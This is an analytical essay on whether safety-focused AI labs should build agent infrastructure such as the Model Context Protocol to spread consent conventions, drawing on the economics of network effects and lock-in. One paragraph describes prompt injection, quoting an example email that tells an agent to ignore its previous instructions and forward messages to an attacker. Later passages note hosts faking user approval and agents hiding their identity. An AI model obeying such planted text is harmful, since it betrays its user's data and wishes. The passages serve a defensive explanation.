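# Should safety-focused AI labs build agent infrastructure to set industry norms?

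## What are AI agents, and what infrastructure connects them to tools?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. While a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting the plan until the task is done or it needs something from the person who assigned it. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the steps as it goes, from older automation, which followed a fixed script.

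Agent infrastructure consists of the protocols, software kits, registries and harnesses through which agents reach tools and data. It matters for safety because part of it determines whether an agent needs a person's permission before reading a file or sending an email. A lab that worries about the risks of AI therefore has a possible reason to build this infrastructure itself, since competitors that adopt its software may also adopt its rules about permission. Whether they do depends a good deal on which piece of software handles permission and who writes it.

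### The four layers of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. In its example, an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model is the trained system that reads each photo, identifies the amount and vendor, and decides what to do next. The tools are the services it can use, here the company's expense software. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the same agent carries different stakes on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

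Anthropic describes the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, such as flagging any expense over $100 or never submitting one without the user's confirmation. In practice, the harness is also a program that runs the loop, passes the model's tool calls to the tools, and applies the user's permissions. A written guardrail works only if the model follows it, while a permission check in the program's code blocks a forbidden call regardless of what the model writes.

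Now suppose the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might recognize that it doesn't know the cap and ask to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. This question comes from the model, which Anthropic trains to pause in ambiguous situations. Anthropic's research on agent use found that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. So an agent may stop for permission because the model judged that it should or because the harness has a rule, and the user can set only the rule in advance.

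Anthropic concludes that focusing on the model alone is not enough, because an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### The Model Context Protocol

AI models need a connection to the tools they use. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic complained that every new data source required its own custom implementation. If *m* AI applications each need to reach *n* services, developers may have to write *m* × *n* connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of *m* + *n* implementations. For 10 applications and 100 services, that is 110 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's open protocol for this purpose.

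MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop. The server is the program that offers tools or data; despite the name, it may run on the user's own computer. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one client for each server. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* is Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's program for writing software. When a developer connects it to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and also to the files on the local disk, the program runs two clients side by side. (Usage is loose here. Anthropic's launch announcement applied the word "client" to the whole AI application.)

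Under the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation and enforces security policies and consent requirements. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The designers wanted servers to be extremely easy to build, so they left the complicated work to the host. The company that makes the host therefore controls how consent requirements are enforced, as Anthropic does for Claude Desktop and Microsoft does for Visual Studio Code.

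### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Claude to find a free half hour with a colleague, Ariel, and send an invitation. The user lets Claude read the calendar freely but wants it to ask before inviting anyone, a combination Anthropic gives as an example of sensible permissions. The calendar is a Google calendar. Google runs an MCP server for it and documents the server in *Configure the Calendar MCP server*.

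1. Before any tool call, the user signs in to Google, and Google displays a consent screen that lists what the application wants to do. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use certain parts of the account. This exchange follows OAuth, the usual standard for granting one application access to another, and engineers call the permitted parts "scopes". Google controls the screen and the user controls the answer.

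2. The client asks the server which tools it has. Google's server returns eight, among them `list_events` and `create_event`, each with a description and the inputs it expects. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and gives the result to the model.

3. The model writes a call to `list_events`. The call does not go straight to Google. The host intercepts it and looks up the user's setting, which is "always allow", so the host asks nothing and the client sends the call with the token attached. Now comes the authorization check, which Google controls. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for authorization, the server must confirm that the token is valid and that it was meant for this server, and must refuse the request otherwise. Google's server returns the events, and the host adds them to the conversation.

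4. The model chooses a slot and writes a call to `create_event` with Ariel as an attendee. The host intercepts this call too, finds the setting "needs approval", and asks the user. This is where consent to the action happens, and the maker of the host controls it. If the user declines, no invitation reaches Google.

5. If the user approves, the client sends the call and Google checks the token again, this time for a scope that covers the creation of events. Google's setup instructions list three scopes, and all three appear from their names to permit only reading, so a token limited to them should fail here. In that case the server should reply with an error that names the missing scope, and the host can send the user back to Google for wider permission. Once the token suffices, Google creates the event and the server returns a confirmation to the model.

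Two companies therefore check the invitation, and Google cannot see whether Anthropic's check took place. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives a sample call to `create_event` from curl, a command-line program for sending web requests. The call consists of an access token, the name of the tool and the details of the event, with no record of whether a person agreed.

Under the current Model Context Protocol rules for tools, a server can respond to a call by requesting further input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Google's servers do this for some sensitive actions. But the host displays the question and sends back the answer, so Google has no independent proof that a person gave it.

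The calendar example also has safeguards that other setups can lack. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings, with no sign-in screen. Office employees may not need to sign in either. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connector once and give every employee access. If the user switches Claude to Auto mode, Claude skips the question in step 4 and acts without approval unless the organization requires it or an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that this check can miss risky actions. Anthropic also tells administrators that settings in Claude can narrow what the Google account permits but can never widen it.

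In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. Calendar entries can also contain hidden instructions, and Google advises users not to let an agent process events from unverified sources.

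### Norms, standards, defaults and laws

Talk of "setting norms" for agents conflates norms, standards, defaults and laws. A norm is a practice that most developers follow and expect of one another, such as asking users before an agent sends anything in their name. It can be unwritten, and a developer who breaks it risks criticism or lost customers. A standard is a written technical agreement, like the MCP specification, that lets products from different makers work together. A default is what a product does when nobody changes its settings. For example, Claude asks before it acts in a user's Google account unless the settings are changed. A law is a rule that a state enforces, for instance with fines.

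Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a standard can recommend a confirmation prompt that few products show by default. A consent convention is a shared practice about when an agent needs the user's permission to read data or act. It could take any of the four forms, and would be much harder to evade in some than in others.

Rules within a standard differ in force. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) follows the convention in internet specifications of using capitalized words to mark the difference: MUST for an absolute requirement, and SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The spread of a safety practice, though, depends on whether a developer who ignores the rule can still connect. A rule is binding if ignoring it makes the connection fail, and advisory otherwise.

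A developer whose application uses Google's calendar server on a user's behalf must tick a box in Google's settings to declare that the application serves an AI agent. This requirement is binding because Google rejects requests from applications without the declaration. By contrast, the rule that a human should be able to deny a tool call is advisory. It was a SHOULD in the first revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), and it still is.

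A rule marked MUST in the MCP specification binds in practice only where somebody else's software checks it. Every request MUST state the protocol version it uses, and a server that doesn't support that version rejects the request, so this rule is largely self-enforcing. Servers also MUST validate all inputs to their tools and limit how often anyone can call them, but a client has no general way to tell whether a server does either, and a server that does neither will connect just as smoothly.

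### Release, donation and use

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software on November 25, 2024. Its employees David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created it. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that the first working version had the Claude Desktop app start each server as a process on the user's computer and exchange messages with it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and named the payments company Block among the early adopters. Anthropic said it wanted to help models give better and more relevant responses. In its later account of agents, it added a security rationale: an open protocol lets developers design security properties into the infrastructure once instead of patching each deployment separately.

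In December 2025, Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that it was giving MCP to a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund, called the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Block also contributed goose, an open-source agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents. Anthropic said that MCP's governance model would remain unchanged, with the project's maintainers still running the protocol day to day.

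At the time of the donation in December, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code programmers use to build clients and servers. On July 28, 2026, when the maintainers published a new version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) put SDK downloads at close to half a billion a month. On the same day, Anthropic put them at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The December figure covers two programming languages and the maintainers' July figure covers four, so they are not strictly comparable, but growth this large is hard to attribute to the change in counting.

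A download count records how often computers fetched a copy of the code. Many fetches come from automated systems that rebuild and test software and download its components afresh each time, so one busy project can account for thousands in a month. The count can also understate use, since a company may fetch a single copy and use it in a product with millions of users. Neither July announcement separates automated or repeat downloads from the rest. The totals are good evidence that developers build with MCP, and do so far more than they did a year earlier, but poor evidence of how many people use it or how many tool calls agents make. Anthropic's report that millions of people a day use the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory is closer to a measure of actual use, though it is the company's own figure and covers only its own product. Download counts also don't show whether users are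 asked for consent, because developers can use the same kit to build a host that asks before every tool call or one that never asks.

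## What exactly is the argument for safety-focused labs building agent infrastructure?

Anthropic's argument for building agent infrastructure is spread across several documents. In a 2023 essay, the company explained why people who fear AI should build it. In a later filmed conversation, its founders explained why rivals might copy its precautions. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 extend this reasoning to agents, though Anthropic leaves some steps unstated.

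### From safety research to a "race to the top"

Most of the reasons that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives concern research and don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could make little progress on them. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

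Anthropic also saw a danger that its own safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies, and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. But it called the choice a balancing act, because too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

In those years, Anthropic struck that balance partly by holding back. It generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the delay at roughly six months and said Anthropic hadn't been sure it wanted to start a race. A lab that releases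 agent tooling early so that others will build on it does nearly the opposite. The 2023 warning applies more strongly to such a lab, because open tooling speeds up every developer's products, not only the lab's own.

Influence over other companies was a minor theme in the 2023 essay. Anthropic suggested that other developers may have a reason to invest in safety techniques if those techniques also make models more valuable. The founders took this idea much further in *Building Anthropic*, a video conversation that Anthropic published no earlier than October 2024. Amodei's often-quoted remark about "gravitational pull" comes from this conversation.

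Dario Amodei argues that the world needs to get from having no powerful AI to having it and having managed it. A company that competes, and sometimes leads, while keeping its systems safe can prove that this is possible, which a company that refuses to build the technology can't do. Once a company has proved it, he says, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great". He attributes the pull to regulation, to people's preferences about where to work and, sometimes, to customers' views. A colleague, discussing the race to the top "that Dario is describing", adds that a careful lab that fails nobly leaves the decisions to people who care less. Another founder compares the process to seat belts, which Anthropic would build and everyone else could copy. The founders call this a bet and say that it could go wrong.

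Amodei says rivals' incentive to follow a lab depends on it showing that it can do well on safety without sacrificing competitiveness. He calls such cases "win-wins". A precaution that reduces sales needs another source of pressure, which for Amodei is partly government. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he hopes the company's voluntary commitments will press competitors to make similar ones and eventually inspire binding regulation. Fortune (2025) likewise describes him as championing both regulation and the race to the top.

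### The application to agents

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) says the company hopes to "help establish emerging standards" and contribute to an ecosystem in which agents align with human values. Most of its examples of human control come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code may read the files in the folder where the user starts it, but must ask before it changes code or systems. The user can grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

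The framework also covers MCP. Anthropic says that "in implementing MCP" it added further controls, such as a choice between one-time and permanent access to information. So this choice is part of Anthropic's implementation, and a rival that adopts the protocol does not automatically get that option.

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic (2026) answered a request for information on agent security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of its argument is about timing. Anthropic wrote that most criminals still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, but that this will change as companies trust agents with more sensitive data. Developers are building the infrastructure now, before such attackers have tested it. Anthropic called open, industry-led standards the fastest path to broad adoption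 of security practices. As an example, it said MCP had gone from release through rapid adoption to donation faster than any formal standards process could.

The example shows only that companies adopted a protocol quickly. Anthropic gave no evidence that they adopted security practices along with it.

A month later, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic argued, alongside its rationale for designing security in once, that open protocols make companies compete on the quality and safety of their agents rather than on who controls the integrations. This is plausible, because if every agent can reach the same tools, a customer can switch to a safer one without losing any connections. Anthropic also conceded that no company can make agents secure on its own, and called for shared benchmarks and for more developers to publish evidence on how people use agents.

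### The argument as six premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents are coming anyway. Other developers will build and deploy them whether or not a safety-focused lab does.
2. Early infrastructure sticks. Once many products depend on a protocol, replacing it costs more than keeping it.
3. The builder can put safety conventions into the infrastructure, such as a rule that an agent asks before it sends an email.
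4. Rivals that adopt the infrastructure take the conventions with it.
5. The conventions reduce harm.
6. The harm they prevent exceeds the harm from faster deployment of agents.

Therefore a safety-focused lab should build agent infrastructure, and should do it early.

Anthropic has long held that AI is coming anyway. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) treats this as one half of the company's founding thesis and the race to the top as the other. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Its NIST submission makes a similar point about agents, warning that overly restrictive deployment could cede ground to companies and countries less concerned with security. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that agents would have spread about as fast without the safety-focused lab's tooling.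 Anthropic doesn't claim this, and it would be an odd claim to make about MCP, since the protocol is meant to make agents easier to connect.

The premise that early infrastructure lasts comes from the reconstruction. In the NIST submission, Anthropic discusses lock-in only as a danger. It fears that prescriptive rules could lock in designs before anyone knows which work best, and that closed integrations could tie customers to one vendor. Both fears assume that early choices last, so Anthropic can hardly reject the premise. The premise should also worry Anthropic, because an early protocol can entrench a bad convention as firmly as a good one, whether a government or a company wrote it.

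Anthropic says outright that a builder can put security into the infrastructure. Its NIST submission gives a small example. Under MCP, a tool's description can mark an action as destructive or irreversible, which signals to the agent that it may be worth pausing. Anthropic adds that no such mechanism is fully reliable on its own.

The next step in the argument is that rivals adopt the conventions along with the infrastructure. This step is again mostly a reconstruction. Anthropic expressed a hope of this kind in its 2025 framework, and Amodei predicts that rivals will follow good safety practice in general if it proves compatible with commercial success. Neither is a claim that developers who adopt a protocol will also adopt the conventions that come with it.

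Anthropic is guarded about whether the conventions reduce harm. It calls approval of individual actions an important backstop, but expects users who face hundreds of actions in a session to click through the prompts without thinking. It wants oversight to shift towards reviewing plans and flagging irreversible steps.

None of the three agent documents compares the harm prevented with the harm from faster deployment. Anthropic raised that problem in 2023 but does not apply it to MCP in these documents. The NIST submission treats wider use of agents mainly as a benefit and weighs security against slower adoption.

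A little algebra helps here. Let *g* be the proportional growth in agent use that the tooling causes, *s* the share of all use in which the conventions take hold because of it, and *r* the fraction of harm that they prevent there. If nothing else changes the harm per task, total harm falls only when

(1 + *g*)(1 − *s* × *r*) < 1.

Suppose the conventions cover half of all use and halve the harm there. Average harm per task then falls by a quarter, so total harm rises if use grows by more than a third. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic offers no estimates of the real ones. The formula also leaves out the benefits of agents, and it overstates the harm from the tooling if the tooling only brings forward use that would have come a year later. Even so, a convention could work well in every product that adopts it while total harm rises.

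### Three channels of influence

A convention can spread from one lab to its rivals through imitation, technical lock-in, or pressure from customers and regulators. These channels work differently enough that evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

With imitation, a rival sees a practice, decides it would benefit from it, and copies it. The founders' own examples in the video are of this kind, and neither involves infrastructure. They say that the three most prominent AI companies had counterparts to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy on safeguards for increasingly capable models, within a few months, and that rivals "almost immediately" cloned the team that tests its models for severe risks. If imitation is enough, a lab can publish a good framework or ship a product with cautious defaults without writing a protocol. Companies can also imitate a retreat.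 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy's 2026 revision by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises the concern that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

Only infrastructure can spread norms through technical lock-in. A company adopts MCP because the tools its customers want already use it, and the company must then follow the protocol's binding requirements even if it has no interest in safety. Lock-in doesn't spread the protocol's recommendations, such as the one that a person be able to deny a tool call.

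One founder recalls in the video that Anthropic first wanted a third party to design the scaling policy, because rivals are less likely to adopt something that comes from one company. Donating MCP to a foundation removed that obstacle for the protocol. It may also have made MCP harder for Anthropic to steer, now that several of its largest competitors support the foundation.

Customers put pressure on labs when they refuse to buy unsafe products. One founder says customers often tell Anthropic they choose Claude because it is safer. In the NIST submission, Anthropic reports that large enterprises and regulated industries need security guarantees before they will adopt agents for sensitive work, so a rival that wants their business has to offer such guarantees. Regulators can go further and require a practice, which is easier when a working example exists because companies can no longer call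 the practice impossible. For agents, however, Anthropic asked the government to prioritize measurement and information-sharing over technical mandates. That approach relies more on pressure from customers, who, according to Anthropic, have no agreed way to measure whether an agent is secure.

### Some better norms, or a safer industry?

The argument has a modest version, that a safety-focused lab can improve some norms at some companies, and a strong version, that the whole industry becomes safer. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, separates the two in *Don't rely on a race to the top*. He accepts that competition brings some improvements, since companies hurry to fix unreliable models when customers complain. But he argues that competitive pressure alone doesn't ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices. He adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic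 has never claimed that a race to the top is sufficient.

Anthropic gives an example in which the modest version of the argument could hold but the stronger one would not. In its NIST submission, it argues that agents should identify themselves to the websites they visit. But if intermediaries use this information to block agents or charge them by default, a developer whose agents hide what they are will do better than one whose agents are open about it. Anthropic calls this a race to the bottom. A lab could build identification into its infrastructure and persuade several careful companies to use it, which would be enough for the modest version, but agents that hid what they are would still get through most easily.

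Building infrastructure can do more good than harm even if the conventions don't reach every developer. But they have to reach enough of the market to outweigh the harm from the extra use that the tooling brings, and a few examples of better norms can't show that they do.

### The tension in the NIST submission

Anthropic told NIST that industry's market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security. But in the same submission, it wrote that the incentive structure for agent tools currently "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly". It said that developers have no shared baseline for what is secure enough, and that they build integrations that expose agents to untrusted input without any checks and configurations that grant far more access than a task requires.

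Anthropic then said that conventions for using a technology safely form "through accumulated experience rather than upfront design". Its example was email, where people took years to learn not to send credit card numbers, though email still allows it. A month later, Anthropic praised open protocols because they let developers design security in once. The email example fits awkwardly with that argument, because people learned to be careful without any help from the protocol.

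On the most charitable reading, the two passages about incentives are compatible because they concern different businesses. The first is about companies that sell agents to large enterprises and regulated industries, which ask about security before they buy. The second is about the open ecosystem of tools, where a developer can publish an MCP server without dealing with such a buyer. Anthropic is also describing a change over time. It expects attacks on agents to become more profitable, and it wants standard evaluations that would let buyers compare products. Buyers who can't tell secure agents from insecure ones can't reward security, so incentives may favor security in principle but do little for it "right now".

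Design and experience can also be reconciled if a protocol keeps changing after its release. Its builders start with the protections they already understand and add others as they learn from failures. Anthropic describes its own products this way. It first gave Claude in Chrome, its browsing agent, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before opening the product to all paying users. It says the question for the wider ecosystem is whether developers can form good instincts fast enough to keep up with adoption. On this reading, the builder of the infrastructure maintains a shared place to record each lesson, so that developers can get the fix without first suffering the failure.

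This is a better argument than the one about designing security in once, but much of the learning happens after the infrastructure has spread. Anthropic could hold Claude in Chrome back while it learned, but it can't do that with an open protocol that thousands of servers already use. Old software also keeps its old behavior until somebody updates it.

The reconciliation also makes it less clear what a safety-focused lab adds. If buyers will soon insist on secure agents, rivals will have to build them no matter who wrote the protocol. Otherwise, rivals have good reason to drop any convention that slows their products, unless their agents can't connect without it. The lab can make the most difference between these cases, with rules that add little burden and that most companies would welcome once they existed, but that no single company would gain enough from to write itself.

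## When does a first mover's safety convention spread through an industry?

Anthropic's argument assumes that early infrastructure stays in use and that rivals who adopt it also adopt its conventions. Both assumptions concern technical standards, which economists have studied closely since the 1980s. Their work explains why a company adopts a competitor's standard and helps show how much of it the company has to accept.

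### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use compatible products. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave the telephone as a direct example, since each new subscriber is one more person to call. The effect can also be indirect. A personal computer is more useful when many people own similar machines, because software companies then write more programs for it. MCP has a similar indirect effect, since AI application makers want the protocol that most tools use, and tool makers want the one that most applications use.

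In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product. Here *r* is what the product alone is worth to that buyer, *y* is the number of people the buyer expects to use compatible products, and *v*(*y*) is the value those people add. This value rises with *y* but flattens out, so the millionth user adds less than the tenth. When two firms compete, *y* includes both firms' customers if their products are compatible and only the seller's own customers if they are not.

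In this model, a firm can come to dominate because buyers expect it to, since they will pay more for the product of a firm they expect to dominate. A market with the same costs and tastes can therefore end up with one seller or several, depending on what buyers expected at the start.

Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favor it. Compatibility gives a small firm access to many new users, but a large firm mostly gives competitors access to its own. If a safety-focused lab hopes to influence its rivals through a shared protocol, the largest rivals, whose products reach the most people, may therefore have the least to gain from joining.

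### Installed base and lock-in

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied what happens when a new standard challenges one that already has users (an "installed base") and users can only switch gradually. Those who switch first bear most of the burden, since few others are compatible with them yet. Users may therefore stay with the old standard even when they would all be better off with the new one, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Newcomers may also rush to a new standard and strand everyone who relied on the old one ("excess momentum").

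Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explained how small accidents can decide which technology builds up the installed base. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. For example, suppose each person's natural favorite is worth 10 more to them than the alternative, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. While the two technologies are within 10 adopters of each other, everyone picks their natural favorite. Once one leads by more than 10, everyone who arrives chooses it, including people who naturally prefer the other. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later exposition, Arthur proved that one technology always reaches such a lead eventually if both kinds of people are equally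 likely to arrive.

The order of arrival therefore determines the outcome, and nobody can predict the winner from costs and preferences alone. The winner may not be the better technology, and Arthur found that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not displace it. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he pointed out that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone chooses rationally.

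*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the best-known historical case, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" layout that put the ten most useful letters in one row.

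When touch typing appeared, its teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Typists found it hard to retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David's history also shows that lock-in is selective. Sholes chose the layout for a machine whose type struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see it. By the time QWERTY became universal, the industry was abandoning that mechanism for one that struck from the front. The layout survived because typists had memorized it, but their skill didn't depend on the mechanism, so manufacturers could replace it. Remington's mechanics had moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers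 by typing TYPE WRITER from a single row, and the R is still there. Lock-in can therefore preserve an arbitrary detail if compatibility requires it, while manufacturers can drop everything else. MCP's binding and advisory requirements differ in the same way.

Not everyone accepts the lesson economists usually draw from QWERTY. David wrote that it was the "wrong system", and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates two claims that the keyboard story tends to blur: that past choices influence later ones, which hardly anyone would deny, and the much stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer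 make sense. David himself said his story was only an illustration and did not establish how often such things happen.

The weak claim is enough to explain how a safety convention that barely burdens developers could last, since nobody has much reason to remove it. But a convention that most developers would rather drop can last only if the strong claim is true, meaning that lock-in can hold an industry to something it would prefer to leave. Liebowitz and Margolis have cast doubt on the most famous example of such lock-in. Evidence that protocols last therefore doesn't show that burdensome safety rules inside them will last too.

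### Why security tends to come later

The first mover also has to win the market before other firms have to follow its convention, and the race to win gives it reasons to postpone security. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Software markets have network effects, programs cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with a dominant firm, so arriving early is extremely important. Anderson concluded that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often perfectly rational.

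A company that wants its platform to dominate must also attract developers to write software for it. Mandatory security makes the platform less valuable to them because it makes their work harder. According to Anderson, this is why vendors shipped platforms with little security, such as early versions of Windows, or with access controls that application developers could easily bypass. Vendors also shifted support costs to users.

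Like any other vendor, a safety-focused lab may lose developers to a more permissive protocol if its own burdens them, and it will then have no installed base through which to spread its safety conventions. MCP servers are easy to build by design, as one would expect from Anderson's argument if the company was trying to win over developers, whatever its motives.

Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. Anderson illustrates the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so buyers find only bad cars, and the price falls to $1,000. Independent evaluation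 could help, but Anderson observed that vendors who choose and pay their evaluator have a reason to look for the one who asks the fewest questions.

Liability can change companies' behavior when buyers can't. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States, but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. His paper helped to found a field, and he later noted in *Security Economics* that the EU had adopted some of the field's studies as policy.

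Engineers who design internet protocols reached a similar conclusion from their own history. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design. They examined eight cases, six of them successes. In five of those six, they judged that the protocol had not sufficiently dealt with the threats against it:

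- HTTP, which carries web pages, at first had no way to keep credit card numbers confidential.
- IPv4, the internet's addressing system, lacked adequate protections, and so did its competitor IPX.
- SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, let an attacker in its first version sit between the two parties.
- WEP, an early method of encrypting Wi-Fi, misused the cipher on which it relied.
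- RADIUS, which checks logins to a network, had no support for confidentiality.

The exception was network address translation, a technique that lets several devices share one internet address. Thaler and Aboba note that it isn't strictly a protocol.

People adopted SSH and WEP for security, yet both had serious flaws. RADIUS is a better test because it beat a competitor, TACACS+, that supported encryption and was better designed in most respects. Thaler and Aboba attribute its success to open maintenance and the early release of its specification and code. They chose their cases as illustrations, so five out of six is not an estimate of how often protocols succeed without good security, but the cases do show that a protocol can succeed without it, even against a more secure alternative.

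"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) found that protocols succeeded early mainly when they met a real need and people could benefit from them before everyone else had adopted them. Attackers often take an interest only once a protocol is widely used. A protocol with security flaws can survive this if its designers left room to extend it. For example, the second version of SSH fixed problems in the first. Security flaws tend to be fatal when a protocol can't be extended. Some early multiplayer games failed because their makers could not stop players from cheating.

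This supports Anthropic's view that a protocol can improve through experience, at least as an account of how protocols survive. It offers much less evidence about what happens to people who use a protocol before it improves.

Thaler and Aboba add that protocols spread most easily when the people who must do the work also benefit. Multicast, which sends one stream of data to many receivers, failed to spread across the wider internet partly because every router along the way had to support it, while applications got most of the benefit. Consent conventions have a similar problem. The maker of the host has to build the prompt and accept a slower product, but the convention mainly protects users and other people, such as a colleague whose private email the agent might otherwise forward.

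### A worked example

Suppose a rival company is deciding whether to adopt a lab's protocol, which comes with a consent convention. In this invented example, compatibility with the protocol's tools is worth 10 to the rival. The convention would add 1 in reputation and subtract 3 for engineering work and slower agents. Rejecting the protocol is worth 0.

| The convention | Adopt both | Adopt the protocol only | Reject the protocol |
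|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, cost 3 | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Binding, cost 3 | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 | Not possible | 0 |
| Binding, cost 12 | 10 + 1 − 12 = −1 | Not possible | 0 |

If the convention is binding, the rival adopts both the protocol and the convention, because the total benefit of 11 exceeds the cost of 3. If the convention is advisory, the rival gets compatibility either way. Following the convention would then add a benefit of only 1 at a cost of 3, so the rival adopts the protocol without it. If the convention is binding and costs 12, the cost exceeds the total benefit of 11, and the rival rejects both.

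A first mover can get rivals to adopt a safety convention only if the benefits of compatibility, plus any small gain in reputation, outweigh the drawbacks of following the convention.

The limit is lower if the rival could build its own protocol. If it would gain 4 by doing so, it would accept a binding convention only if the cost were below 7. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) uses "forking" for cases in which some companies want to coordinate and others don't. A large company with many developers of its own is the most likely to fork, so a strict protocol may lose the rival that the lab most wanted to bind.

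Compatibility will also be worth less than 10 on the day of release. If only a few tools use the protocol, it may be worth 1, and a binding convention that costs 3 will keep the rival out (2 against 3). The rival may still join if it expects the protocol to dominate, since it will then count the future benefits. Otherwise the lab has to wait until more tools use the protocol. By then, thousands of products may already work without the convention, and a new binding rule would cut them off. A first mover's power over its rivals therefore tends to grow as the protocol becomes harder to change. Farrell and Klemperer, who survey research on network effects and switching costs, describe a similar pattern in markets. Competition between incompatible networks is at first unstable and sensitive to small events, but later it tips to one of them, after which entry is hard.

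Finally, the example assumes that a rival can't fake compliance, but an MCP host can report an approval that no user gave. If faking costs nothing and nobody notices, the rival gets 11 by pretending and 8 by complying.

### Six conditions for a convention to spread

A first mover's convention is more likely to spread if it meets the following conditions.

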